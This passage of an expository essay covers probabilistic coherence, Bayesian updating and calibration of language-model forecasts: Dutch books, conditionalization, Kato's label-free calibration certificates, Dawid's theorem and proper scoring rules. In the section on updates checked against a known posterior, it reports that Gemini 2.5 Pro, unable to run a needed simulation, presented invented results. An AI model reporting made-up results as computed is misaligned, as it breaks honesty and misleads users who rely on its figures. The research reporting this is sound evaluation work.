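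The standard objection, from Bas van Fraassen, is that the bettor has to know today that the model will say 0.4, because if it were going to say 0.8, the bettor would need the opposite bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument counts only against planning to depart from conditionalization. Someone who arrives at a new opinion without any plan gives the bettor nothing to exploit in advance.

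Dmitri Gallow raised another objection, based on what other evidence might have been received. Suppose one of three equally likely suspects, X, Y and Z, is guilty, and an informant will truthfully say either "X or Y" or "Y or Z". Conditionalizing on either statement raises the probability of Y from ⅓ to ½. A bettor can therefore buy a ticket on Y from someone who follows this rule for ⅓ today, sell it back for ½ tomorrow and keep ⅙ whoever is guilty. Conditionalizing is safe from such bets only if the possible pieces of evidence exclude each other and cover every case. A tester who picks which true facts to show a model is like the informant, and a model that takes this choice into account may be right not to conditionalize on the facts alone.

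When the evidence meets that condition, conditionalization implies that today's probability equals the expected value of the later one. If a power failure has a probability of 0.6 with a storm and 0.1 without, and the storm has a probability of 0.5, today's probability of a failure must be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Probabilities that behave this way have the martingale property. They may change a lot, but not in a predictable direction.

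This requirement also has exceptions. In William Talbott's example, someone who ate spaghetti last night is 99 percent sure of it today. They eat spaghetti one day in ten, so they expect that in a year, when they have forgotten the meal, they will assign only a 10 percent probability to having eaten spaghetti that night. It would be absurd to lower today's probability to match.

### A model with no earlier self

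A language model in a new session is a little like Talbott's diner, since it has lost whatever it was told in the previous session. It also has no record of its earlier answers, so it has no earlier opinion to be consistent with. The tester has to construct the "earlier" and "later" opinions from two prompts, the second of which contains everything in the first plus the evidence. Like any test across separate sessions, this assumes that the two answers can be treated as one agent's.

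Van Fraassen's objection is weaker for a model than for a person. The tester can give the model a prompt that reports the storm before any storm has come, and see what price it quotes. Random sampling aside, the model's weights already determine how it will respond to the evidence. For a fixed model, the difference between supposing and learning is therefore a difference in wording between a prompt that says "if the storm arrives" and one that says "the storm has arrived". A gap between the two answers is more like quoting two prices for the same bet, which violates the law of one price, than like a change of mind.

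The wordings are not fully equivalent, because a model may doubt what a prompt reports. Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of conditionalization handles this by weighting the old conditional probabilities by the new probabilities of the conditions. If the model now gives the storm a probability of 0.9, its probability of a power failure should be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. A tester who expected 0.6 would wrongly report an error, so it helps to ask for the new probability of the storm too.

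### Separate chats and a single dialogue

The October 2026 study *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested ordinary coherence before updating, since numbers that don't form a probability distribution cannot be a sensible response to evidence. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B 30 scenarios drawn from forecasting questions, ten each for differently described, nested and complementary events. When each question was asked in a separate chat, the answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and event type.

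Some of the gaps were large. Gemini gave a probability of 0.35 to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026, and 0.88 to neither happening. It gave 0.60 to Russia controlling at least 70 percent of Donbass at the end of October, and 0.80 to it controlling at least 75 percent. It gave 0.03 to a conflict between India and Pakistan causing at least 1,000 deaths, but 0.10 to the death toll in such a conflict being one that would "reach four figures".

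When the questions were asked in one dialogue, the violation rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Similarly, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence had almost disappeared when it received its whole panel at once.

The high rates for separate chats may overstate incoherence, because the study counted any deviation, including those due to random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. One pair of descriptions was also not equivalent. Qwen gave a probability of 0.70 to courts blocking certain restrictions on postal ballots and 0.60 to courts striking them down. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so those two answers may be coherent.

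### Updates checked against the model's own answers

"A and B" is the same event as "B and A", so the product rule can be applied in either order. Equating the two results gives Bayes' theorem, here for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)}{P(E)}.$$

For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, $P(H)$ is the prior, $P(E\mid H)$ the likelihood and $P(H\mid E)$ the posterior. A tester can ask a model for its priors and likelihoods, calculate the posterior they imply and compare it with the posterior the model states. The comparison needs no outcome label, because every number comes from the model.

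*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested updating on evidence with the game of 20 Questions, using 40 target animals. Each model judged how well each animal fitted all the answers so far. In separate prompts, it gave the probability of each answer for each animal, and the researchers multiplied these to get the implied posterior. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models' judgments soon departed from their own implied posteriors. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

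Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the answers are independent for a given animal. A model might be unsure whether a hippopotamus counts as aquatic and give "yes" a probability of 0.5 for both "Is it aquatic?" and "Does it live in water?". The product is 0.25, but the two answers will probably agree, so a coherent probability of two yeses could be close to 0.5. Part of the measured inconsistency could come from this assumption.

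Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* describes their benchmark as the product of the model's own priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues attribute this to errors in the probabilities used in the calculation. For instance, a model's stated probabilities may imply that a symptom is nine times as likely with a disease as without it, when it is really twice as likely. If the disease has a prior probability of 0.5, exact updating raises it to 0.9. Moving only halfway to 0.9 gives 0.7, which is less consistent with the stated probabilities but much closer to the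 correct 0.67.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property on multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question many times in a row, with each answer visible to the model when it gave the next. Under the martingale property, if the model first gives option A a probability of 0.6, its probability for A on the second answer must also average 0.6 across the possible first answers. For example, it could give A a probability of 0.7 after answering A and 0.45 after answering anything else, since 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6.

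On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five answers that the model had generated independently reduced the drift. Fine-tuning the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones also reduced it, and this again requires no labels.

Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On the commonsense benchmark, Llama was right 78 percent of the time when asked directly and only 50 percent when its answer came from a long run without the added answers. The instruction to keep answering evidently changed the model's answers, and the stability of the probabilities did not offset the loss of accuracy. Tuning did not always improve calibration either. On one set of science questions, the calibration error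 rose from 0.125 for direct answers to 0.194 after tuning with one added answer, but fell to 0.085 with five.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) checks whether conditional probabilities average to the overall probability. A model that fails such a test may still be honest, because, as the paper points out, a decision maker can truthfully report inconsistent beliefs.

Larger and more capable language models seem to update more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found this pattern in models from five families that had received only pre-training.

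### Updates checked against a known posterior

Other studies specify the whole process that generates the evidence, so the correct posterior is known. A coherent model can still fail these tests. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 80 percent of the time. After one head, the probability that the coin is biased is 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62. A model that starts with a probability of 0.1 that the coin is biased and correctly applies Bayes' rule will reach about 0.15. No Dutch book exists against this model, so its error shows up only when its answer is compared with the correct posterior.

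*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found something close to this with biased coins. The models broadly followed Bayesian updating, and their errors came mainly from poor priors. A test that reported only the distance from the correct posterior would not have distinguished poor priors from faulty updating.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* removed this ambiguity by stating the prior and all the distributions in the prompt. In its invented world, a model had to identify one of eight proteins from up to six experiments. In a smaller example with four proteins, the correct posterior after one measurement was 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and the exact correct values with reasoning.

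A harder version had no exact formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly stated that it needed a simulation, but it could not run one and reported invented results. It gave one protein a posterior probability of 0.847, when the correct value was 0.261. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266. It had set up the problem correctly both times, so the first error was in the calculation.

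Outside such invented worlds, the "correct" posterior often depends on the tester's assumptions. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 stated beliefs about an opponent's poker hand from Llama-3.1-70B. These were slightly closer to a posterior based on the cards alone than to one that also used the opponent's bets, by 0.014 on a measure of distance between distributions. That suggests the model gave the bets too little weight, but only if the opponent plays as assumed in calculating the second posterior.

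Researchers can also train a model to match a known posterior. Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on the predictions of a Bayesian model, and Andrews reports that this greatly improved their use of Bayes' rule and that the improvement carried over to new tasks. This method requires someone to specify the right prior and likelihoods first, whereas Kim and colleagues' tuning uses only the model's own answers.

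## What does coherence prove about calibration, and calibration about coherence?

Neither property guarantees the other, as two simple forecasters show on Andrews and Sarkar's panel of 14 events. A constant forecaster gives every event a probability of 0.5. Wherever the return falls, it lands in one of the four single ranges, three of the six pairs of ranges and three of the four sets of three, so exactly 7 of the 14 events happen. If a tester pools all the answers, the forecaster's calibration error is zero, but its answers are incoherent, with an arbitrage profit of 0.25.

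A dogmatic forecaster is certain that the return will be 1 or above. It gives a probability of 1 to the seven events that include this range and 0 to the other seven. These answers are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is sure that all share prices will rise by exactly 150 percent. But if the return never reaches 1, then each day four of the seven events given probability 1 fail to occur and four of the seven given probability 0 occur, so the pooled calibration error is 4/7, or about 0.57.

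The constant forecaster does well only because pooling lets its errors cancel. Its probabilities are on average too high for the single ranges and too low for the sets of three. Scoring each question separately exposes these errors. Let $f_1,\dots,f_4$ be the frequencies of the four ranges over many days. They add up to 1, so the four gaps $0.5-f_k$ add up to $2-1=1$, and the average absolute error on these questions is at least 0.25. The same holds for the sets of three, which are the complements of the single ranges. Even if the pairs have no error, the average over the 14 questions is at least 2/14, or about 0.14.

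| Forecaster | Arbitrage profit | Calibration error, answers pooled | Calibration error, averaged over separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | at least 0.14 |
| Certain of "1 or above", which never happens | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The tester can derive the figure of 0.14 without outcome labels, from the answers and the fact that exactly one range occurs each day. Incoherence can therefore prove that a forecaster is miscalibrated if the tester scores each question separately.

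### Calibrated questions have coherent averages

In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) works out how much a tester can prove in this way. The tester asks the same panel of questions about many cases, such as trading days or news articles. A question is calibrated by itself if its answers are calibrated when taken separately from the answers to other questions. Its average answer then equals the overall frequency of the event. The frequencies of all the events come from one probability distribution, which gives each possible world the share of cases in which it occurred. So if every question is calibrated by itself, the average answers are coherent.

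A model whose average probabilities are incoherent cannot be calibrated. Suppose its answers average 0.8 for one event and 0.2 for a wider event that contains it. The narrower event cannot happen more often than the wider one, so the possible frequencies closest to these averages are equal. Moving both averages to a common value takes a total change of at least 0.6, so the calibration error averages at least 0.3 per question.

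By the same reasoning, calibration error limits how incoherent the average answers can be. If the average calibration error, measured with labels, is 0.02 over the questions in a panel, changes averaging at most 0.02 per question would be enough to make the average answers coherent.

Individual sets of answers have no such guarantee. In Kato's counterexample, with rain as the event, a model answers "Will it rain?" with 0 on dry days and 1 on rainy days, and "Will it stay dry?" with 0.5 every day. Its answers to each question are calibrated, since half the days are dry. But the two answers add up to 0.5 on dry days and 1.5 on rainy ones, so a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.25 every day.

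Making these answers coherent would make them less calibrated. The smallest equal changes that do this turn 0 and 0.5 into 0.25 and 0.75 on dry days, and 1 and 0.5 into 0.75 and 0.25 on rainy days. The calibration error rises from 0 to 0.25, although the Brier score improves from 0.125 to 0.0625.

The developer's documentation for Jev, a commercial model, describes the model as calibrated. Kato reports that the documentation for one version also included a question and its negation whose probabilities added up to 1.19, and advised users not to rely on arithmetic identities between separate questions. A model can be calibrated despite such violations, because they may cancel on average.

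In Li and colleagues' test, however, the errors did not cancel. Jev's probabilities for single labels were 0.047 too high on average. Apart from sampling error, this proves that its average calibration error on those questions was at least 0.047, whatever the correct labels were.

### Three kinds of calibration

A model whose averages are coherent can still be refuted. Kato's second example has four equally common cases and two questions, one about an event A and one about its complement.

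| Case | Answer for "A" | Answer for "not A" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

The smallest calibration error that fits these answers depends on which cases the tester groups together when comparing stated probabilities with frequencies.

| Kind of calibration | Cases grouped together | Minimum error per question |
|---|---|---|
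| On average | All cases | 0 |
| Question by question | Cases where this question received the same answer | 1/16 |
| Joint | Cases where every question received the same answer | 3/16 |

The answers to both questions average 1/2, so they could match the overall frequencies exactly, and the minimum for calibration on average is 0.

Joint calibration treats each row of the first table as a separate group. In each group, the frequencies of A and not A must add up to 1, but the answers miss this total by 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The error per question is at least half the gap, so it is at least 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 in the four groups, and at least 3/16 on average.

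For question-by-question calibration, suppose that A occurs exactly when the model gives it a probability of 1. The answers for A are then perfect. The answer 1/2 for "not A", given in cases 1 and 2, is also calibrated, because "not A" occurs only in case 1. Only the answers 3/4 and 1/4 are miscalibrated, each by 1/4, since "not A" always occurs in case 3 and never in case 4. The error for "not A" averages 1/8 over the four cases, and the average for the two questions is 1/16.

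A bettor can prove that no other outcomes would give a smaller calibration error. The bettor may trade at most one ticket per question and must base each stake only on the answer to that question. Such bets have an expected profit of zero if the answers are calibrated question by question, and otherwise the expected profit cannot exceed the calibration error. The error must therefore be at least as large as any profit the bettor can guarantee.

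The bettor buys A when its price is 0 and sells it when its price is 1. Neither trade can lose money. The bettor also buys "not A" at 3/4, sells it at 1/4 and doesn't trade it at 1/2. In case 3, the bettor buys both tickets for 3/4 and collects 1. In case 4, the bettor sells both for 5/4 and pays out 1. The guaranteed profit in each of these two cases is 1/4, or 1/8 per question, so the average over all four cases is 1/16 per question.

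Under this restriction, the bettor has no guaranteed profit in cases 1 and 2. To profit from them, the bettor would have to buy "not A" in case 1 and sell it in case 2, but can't tell the cases apart because the price of "not A" is 1/2 in both. A bettor who could see both answers would know which case it was and make 3/16 on average.

Kato proves that this correspondence holds whenever the answers take finitely many values. The bettor's largest guaranteed average profit then equals the smallest calibration error that fits the answers. Fixed stakes correspond to calibration on average, stakes that depend on one question's answer correspond to question-by-question calibration, and stakes that depend on every answer correspond to joint calibration. The proof uses linear-programming duality, as the earlier proof for arbitrage profit did.

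Andrews and Sarkar's procedure chooses new stakes for each stock-day based on all 14 answers, so a positive profit refutes joint calibration. It doesn't necessarily refute question-by-question calibration, which is closer to what people usually mean by "calibration". In the four-case example, reporting the average distance from coherence as calibration error would give three times the error that can be proved from the answers.

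The average arbitrage profit limits how much calibration error a tester can prove from a model's answers alone. It measures the largest change needed in any answer to make the answers coherent, and the average change cannot be greater than the largest. GPT-OSS-120B had an average profit of 0.0021, so a tester cannot use its answers to the basic panel alone to prove an average calibration error above 0.0021 per question. Its actual error could be far larger. As models become more coherent, testers can prove less about their calibration with this method.

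### A minimum of zero and the question at fault

When every set of answers is coherent, the minimum calibration error is zero. The tester cannot rule out that the outcomes in each case are drawn from the distribution the model stated, which would make the model calibrated in all three senses. Suppose a model gives A and not A probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 in half the cases, and 0.7 and 0.3 in the rest, while a fair coin decides A. The model's calibration error is 0.2, but the tester cannot detect it from the answers alone.

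Incoherent answers can also escape refutation. In another of Kato's examples, a model answers two kinds of questions about a fair die. When asked to divide probability among the six faces, it gives 0.83 to a face picked at random and 0.034 to each of the others. When asked about one face at a time, it always answers 1/6. The 0.83 is badly overconfident, because the picked face comes up only one time in six. Yet the question-by-question minimum is zero, because a tester who sees only the answers can't rule out that the picked face comes up 83 percent of the time.

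Incoherent answers guarantee a minimum calibration error across the panel as a whole, but they don't show which answers are wrong. If a model gives 0.8 to rain and 0.8 to no rain every day, its average error across the two questions is at least 0.3. If it rains on 80 percent of days, the first answer is perfect and the second is off by 0.6. If it rains on 20 percent of days, the reverse is true. Neither answer alone would prove any error, because an event that is neither certain nor impossible can occur with any frequency.

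Kato proves that asking more questions does not help, because the tester can always attribute the extra contradictions to the answers to the other questions and leave the question of interest as well calibrated as before. The tester can conclude only that at least one question has an error as large as the question-by-question minimum. The joint minimum does not support even that conclusion, because it can be positive when every question is calibrated by itself, as in the example of the rainy and dry days.

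The tester needs outside information to tell which answer is wrong. For example, if past records show that the model's probabilities of rain are calibrated, the error must be in its probabilities of no rain. Identifying the error this way requires outcome labels for at least one of the questions.

### Why rounding can change the result

The question-by-question minimum is very sensitive to small differences between answers. In the rain counterexample, the model answers "Will it stay dry?" with 0.5 every day, and the minimum is zero. If it instead answers 0.499 on days when it gives rain a probability of 0, and 0.501 on days when it gives rain a probability of 1, the minimum jumps to 0.2505, even though nobody would notice the difference in practice.

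The jump occurs because the answers 0.499 and 0.501 belong to separate groups. On every day with the answer 0.499 for dry weather, the stated probability of rain is 0. For both answers to be calibrated, 49.9 percent of those days would have to be dry and none rainy. But the two frequencies must add up to 1, so the answers fall short by 0.501, or 0.2505 per question. When both kinds of day had the answer 0.5, they formed one group, and the contradictions cancelled.

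Rounding the answers to two decimal places turns 0.499 and 0.501 back into 0.50, which returns the minimum to zero. The calibration error has the same flaw when a tester with labels groups only identical answers. Sorting answers into bins avoids some of this, but an answer that crosses a bin edge can still change the result abruptly.

Kato's remedy is to make the bettor's stakes change gradually with the price. If $H$ is the fastest rate at which a stake may change, the stakes at two prices can differ by at most $H$ times the difference in price. For answers of $0.5-\varepsilon$ and $0.5+\varepsilon$ in the rain example, the stable minimum is

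$$\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\min\{1,H\varepsilon\}.$$

With $H=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is about 0.0013 instead of 0.2505. It grows smoothly as the answers move apart and reaches 0.15 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. If the answers shift by an average of $d$ per question, the stable minimum moves by at most $(1+H)d$.

The stable minimum is still a valid lower limit on the calibration error, and for any positive $H$ it is above zero if and only if the exact minimum is. But it can be much smaller than the exact minimum, and Kato proves that no minimum that changes continuously with the answers can always stay within a fixed factor of the exact one.

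### Seven certificates from real predictors

Kato tested the method in a preregistered study of four predictors:

- Jev
- Eikos-4B, an open-weight model built for decisions of the same kind
- Qwen3.5-4B, the language model on which Eikos is based
- a classifier based on DeBERTa-v3-large, which scores whether a text implies a given statement

The predictors classified news articles by topic and encyclopedia entries by subject. For each article, they gave 12 probabilities. Four came from a multiple-choice question about the topic, four from questions such as "Is the topic sports?" and four from questions such as "Is the topic something other than sports?" For each encyclopedia entry, they gave 47 probabilities, including some for groups such as "an animal or a plant".

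A finite sample of answers can look more incoherent than the predictor really is, so Kato used a lower confidence limit, which the study calls a certificate. To test whether the stable minimum exceeds some value $\tau$, an imaginary bettor starts with a capital of 1. Before each item, the bettor fixes the stakes from earlier items and risks a fraction $\lambda_s$ of the capital on the guaranteed profit $d_s$ being greater than $\tau$. After $t$ items, the capital is

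$$\prod_{s=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_s(d_s-\tau)\bigr).$$

If the true minimum is no greater than $\tau$, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 140 is at most 1 in 140. The tester rejects $\tau$ when the capital reaches 140. The certificate is the highest value rejected so far, to the nearest thousandth. The tester can check it after any item without raising the risk of error, and the chance that at least one of the study's seven certificates is too high is at most 5 percent. These guarantees assume that the items are independent draws from one population.

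| Predictor | News articles | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | no certificate |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven certificates were positive, and each became positive after 170 to 1,580 items. The final values use 2,000 to 10,000 items. Jev has no certificate for the encyclopedia entries because its results in a 200-item pilot did not meet the study's criterion for further testing.

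The certificate of 0.194 means that Qwen3.5-4B's calibration error on the encyclopedia questions, averaged with the study's fixed weights, is at least 0.194. Kato also estimated the errors using the correct labels, and the certificates were between about half and nine tenths of these estimates. On these tasks, a tester without labels could therefore have detected a large part of the miscalibration.

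The certificates mostly detected incoherence in the average answers. Kato compared the method with a simpler one that uses the same stakes whatever the answers are. The simpler method gave a slightly higher limit for five of the seven pairs of predictor and data set. When both methods learned their stakes in the same way, letting the stakes depend on the answers added at most 0.008.

The DeBERTa classifier also shows the danger of using the exact minimum. Nearly all its answers to a question were different numbers, so almost every item formed its own group. On the encyclopedia entries, the exact minimum computed from the sample was higher than every estimate of the calibration error made with labels, which would be impossible for a true minimum.

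These predictors are classifiers and small models, and none of them wrote out its probabilities. Kato took Qwen3.5-4B's probabilities from those it assigned to tokens such as "Yes" and "No". For another Qwen model, Li and colleagues found that this method gave much less coherent probabilities than asking for a number. A large language model that writes out its probabilities might therefore have much smaller certificates. Kato also tested only one predictor of each type, so the results cannot explain the differences between them.

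### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated. Each day, the forecaster gives a probability that it will rain the next day, and learns the outcome before making another forecast. Someone else selects days by any rule that doesn't use their outcomes, such as taking all days with a forecast near 0.3. If infinitely many days are selected, the forecaster must be certain that the frequency of rain on those days and the average forecast for them will converge.

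The reason is that a coherent forecaster cannot expect its next forecast to be wrong in a particular direction. Let $p_i$ be the forecast for day $i$ and $y_i$ its outcome label. Given everything the forecaster knows beforehand, the expected value of $y_i-p_i$ is zero, since $p_i$ is its own probability of rain. The errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated in the forecaster's view. Each has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the day of the forecast, which is at most 1/4, so the variance of the average error over $n$ selected days is at most

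$$\frac{1}{n^2}\times\frac{n}{4}=\frac{1}{4n}.$$

Over 10,000 days, the standard deviation of the average error is at most 0.005. By Chebyshev's inequality, the forecaster can assign at most a 1 percent probability to an average error of 0.05 or more. Dawid uses a martingale convergence theorem to extend this to the limit, where the forecaster must be certain that the average error approaches zero.

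A coherent forecaster that doesn't learn the outcomes may expect to be miscalibrated. Suppose it knows that a coin lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time, and considers the two equally likely. If it never sees a toss, it will forecast 0.5 every time, but it knows that the long-run frequency of heads will be 0.2 or 0.8, so it is certain that it will be miscalibrated. If it sees each result, its forecasts soon approach the true frequency. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) conclude in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated if it knows all previous outcomes, but otherwise expects this only under further conditions.

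A language model that answers questions in separate sessions usually is not told the outcomes between them, so even if its answers were perfectly coherent, Dawid's theorem would not imply that it expects to be calibrated.

### Why the expectation is no evidence

Where the theorem does apply, it shows only that the forecaster is certain of being calibrated, and the forecaster can be wrong. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but a few days of ordinary weather would prove them wrong. Someone else could be just as sure that it will rain only on even-numbered days, and so just as certain of being calibrated, but the two cannot both be right.

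The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld concluded in 1985 that expecting to be calibrated in the long run gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, because every coherent forecaster who gets feedback expects this. *The calibration question* (1984) defines calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, so that every coherent opinion is well calibrated. Under that definition, coherence proves calibration, but a tester would still have to compare the forecasts with outcomes to find out whether they match.

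Dawid had thought it doubtful but possible that a coherent forecaster could learn from its record well enough to be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) proved that no such forecaster exists. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) presents the argument as a game against nature. Whenever the forecaster gives snow a probability below 0.5, nature makes it snow, and whenever the probability is 0.5 or more, nature keeps the day clear. At least one of these two groups of days goes on forever, and in that group the average forecast never approaches the frequency of snow, which is 1 for the low forecasts and 0 for the others.

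Belot argues that such failures are the rule. The argument uses a game in which two players take turns adding days to an endless weather record. The first adds whatever days they like. The second uses nature's strategy until the forecaster's average error on either the low or the high forecasts reaches at least 0.25, and then ends the turn. The second player can do this on every turn, however well the forecaster has done so far, so the error never settles at zero. By a theorem about games of this kind, the records on which a given forecaster is calibrated form a "meagre" set, a topologist's term for a negligible set.

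A coherent forecaster is therefore certain that it will succeed at a task where, in this sense, failure is typical. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, regards similar results about convergence to the truth as a defect of Bayesian accounts of rationality, because such accounts require a kind of arrogance.

The argument assumes that topology is the right way to judge what is typical, which is disputable. Someone who forecasts 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin will be calibrated with probability 1, yet the sequences on which they are calibrated also form a meagre set. Sequences that are typical in Belot's sense have frequencies that never converge, and most forecasters have no reason to expect them. Dawid's proof also uses countable additivity, the rule for adding infinitely many probabilities, which some philosophers reject. Without this rule, a coherent forecaster may doubt that they will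 be calibrated in the limit. The bound for 10,000 days does not need the rule, so even these forecasters must be confident that they will be calibrated over long finite periods.

Dawid was uneasy about the theorem too. Suppose it has rained on only 20 percent of the days for which a forecaster gave a 0.3 probability of rain. Lowering the next such forecast to about 0.2 seems sensible, but it would be incoherent, because the forecaster already knew this record when arriving at 0.3. Dawid thought a forecaster should nevertheless respond to strong evidence of miscalibration, and wrote that "my confidence in the universal applicability of the theory of coherence is shaken".

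Dawid saw no dilemma for a constructed system that outputs probabilities, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users never treat it as infallible and can modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with what happens.

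## Are more coherent forecasts more accurate?

A coherent forecaster can be much less accurate than an incoherent one. On the panel of 14 events, the coherent forecaster who is certain of a return of 1 or above has a Brier score of 0.57 when that never happens, while the incoherent forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. But for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set would have a lower total squared error whatever happened. This doesn't show that the more coherent of two models is usually more accurate, which can only be tested by comparing their forecasts with outcomes.

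### A better score in every possible world

De Finetti also defined coherence using penalties instead of bets. The penalty for each stated probability is the squared difference between it and its outcome label. A set of probabilities is coherent if no other set has a lower total penalty in every possible world. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that the same sets are coherent under this criterion and the betting criterion. For a conditional probability, the penalty applies only if the condition is true, just as the seller refunds a called-off ticket if the condition is false.

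The table gives the total squared error for two incoherent pairs of answers about rain and their nearest coherent pairs.

| Probabilities of rain and no rain | Total if it rains | Total if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Repaired to 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Repaired to 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

Both repairs lower the total squared error by 0.02 whether or not it rains, but they do not improve every answer. If it rains, moving the probability of rain from 0.9 to 0.8 raises that answer's squared error from 0.01 to 0.04. The total falls only because the other answer improves by more. A user who asked only about rain would then have been better off with the original answer.

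The proof is geometric. Let $p$ be the point for the stated probabilities, $q$ the nearest coherent point and $w$ the point for any possible world. In the triangle they form, the angle at $q$ cannot be less than 90 degrees. If it were, a short step from $q$ towards $w$ would lead closer to $p$. Every point on that path is coherent, because the coherent region is convex, so $q$ would not have been the nearest. With a right or obtuse angle at $q$, Pythagoras' theorem becomes an inequality:

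$$\|p-w\|^2\;\ge\;\|q-w\|^2+\|p-q\|^2 .$$

The squared distance from $p$ to $w$ is the total squared error of $p$ in that world. Moving from $p$ to $q$ therefore reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance between $p$ and $q$, whichever world is the actual one.

Making forecasts coherent can reduce their error by more than the guaranteed minimum. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a forecaster who assigns 0.95 to an event and 0.55 to a wider event that contains it. The nearest coherent forecast assigns 0.75 to both, which reduces the total squared error by at least 0.08. The reduction is exactly 0.08 if both events happen or neither does. If only the wider event happens, the error falls by 0.48, from 1.105 to 0.625.

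Predd and colleagues credit the result for squared error to de Finetti and prove that it extends to every continuous proper scoring rule. Each rule has its own measure of distance, for which a similar inequality holds. The logarithmic score, for example, is $-\ln$ of the probability given to what happened. Under this rule, the best repair of 0.9 and 0.3 is about 0.82 and 0.18.

They also prove the converse, that no other forecast scores at least as well as a coherent one in every world. Someone who believes the distribution behind a coherent forecast expects a better score from reporting that forecast than from reporting any other. This couldn't be true if another forecast scored at least as well in every world.

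A partial repair helps too. Dragonevskiy points out that the geometric argument works for any closed convex region that contains all the possible worlds. If a panel is too large for the full linear program, a tester can enforce only some of the rules, such as the one for negation, and still improve the total Brier score in every world.

### How large the guaranteed gain is

The gain depends on a squared distance, so it is tiny when the incoherence is small. Under the distribution behind $q$, no other set of probabilities has an expected total Brier score more than $\|p-q\|^2$ below that of $p$, so no correction can guarantee a larger gain. If the arbitrage profit is $\varepsilon$, there is a coherent set of probabilities in which each one is within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding answer. The guaranteed improvement in the average Brier score is therefore at most $\varepsilon^2$.

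On a stock-day with GPT-OSS-120B's average arbitrage profit of 0.0021, that limit is about 0.000004. The Brier scores of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested differed by up to 0.019, so the improvement guaranteed by making this model coherent would be tiny by comparison.

The gain would matter for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model. At least one answer has to move by the full arbitrage profit $\varepsilon$, so the guaranteed gain per event is at least $\varepsilon^2/14$. The average profit is 0.1994, so the guaranteed gain is at least 0.0028 on average.

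### Ten checks on models from 2024

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares coherence with accuracy on questions about real events. It uses 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 generated from news articles. All of them resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

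GPT-4o then turned these into groups of linked questions. From a single question, it wrote a negation or a paraphrase. From a pair, it wrote questions about whether both events would happen, whether either would, or whether one would happen given the other. A language model scored how relevant the paired questions were to each other, to avoid unrelated pairs such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejected groups whose questions lacked the intended logical relation. The forecasting model answered every question separately.

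Paleka and colleagues used two measures of inconsistency. Their arbitrage measure differs from the arbitrage profit defined earlier, because the bettor trades with a market maker whose prices move with each trade. It equals the largest improvement in the total logarithmic score that a repair can guarantee. For an event given $p$ and its complement given $p'$, it is

$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-p')}+\sqrt{(1-p)p'}\right).$$

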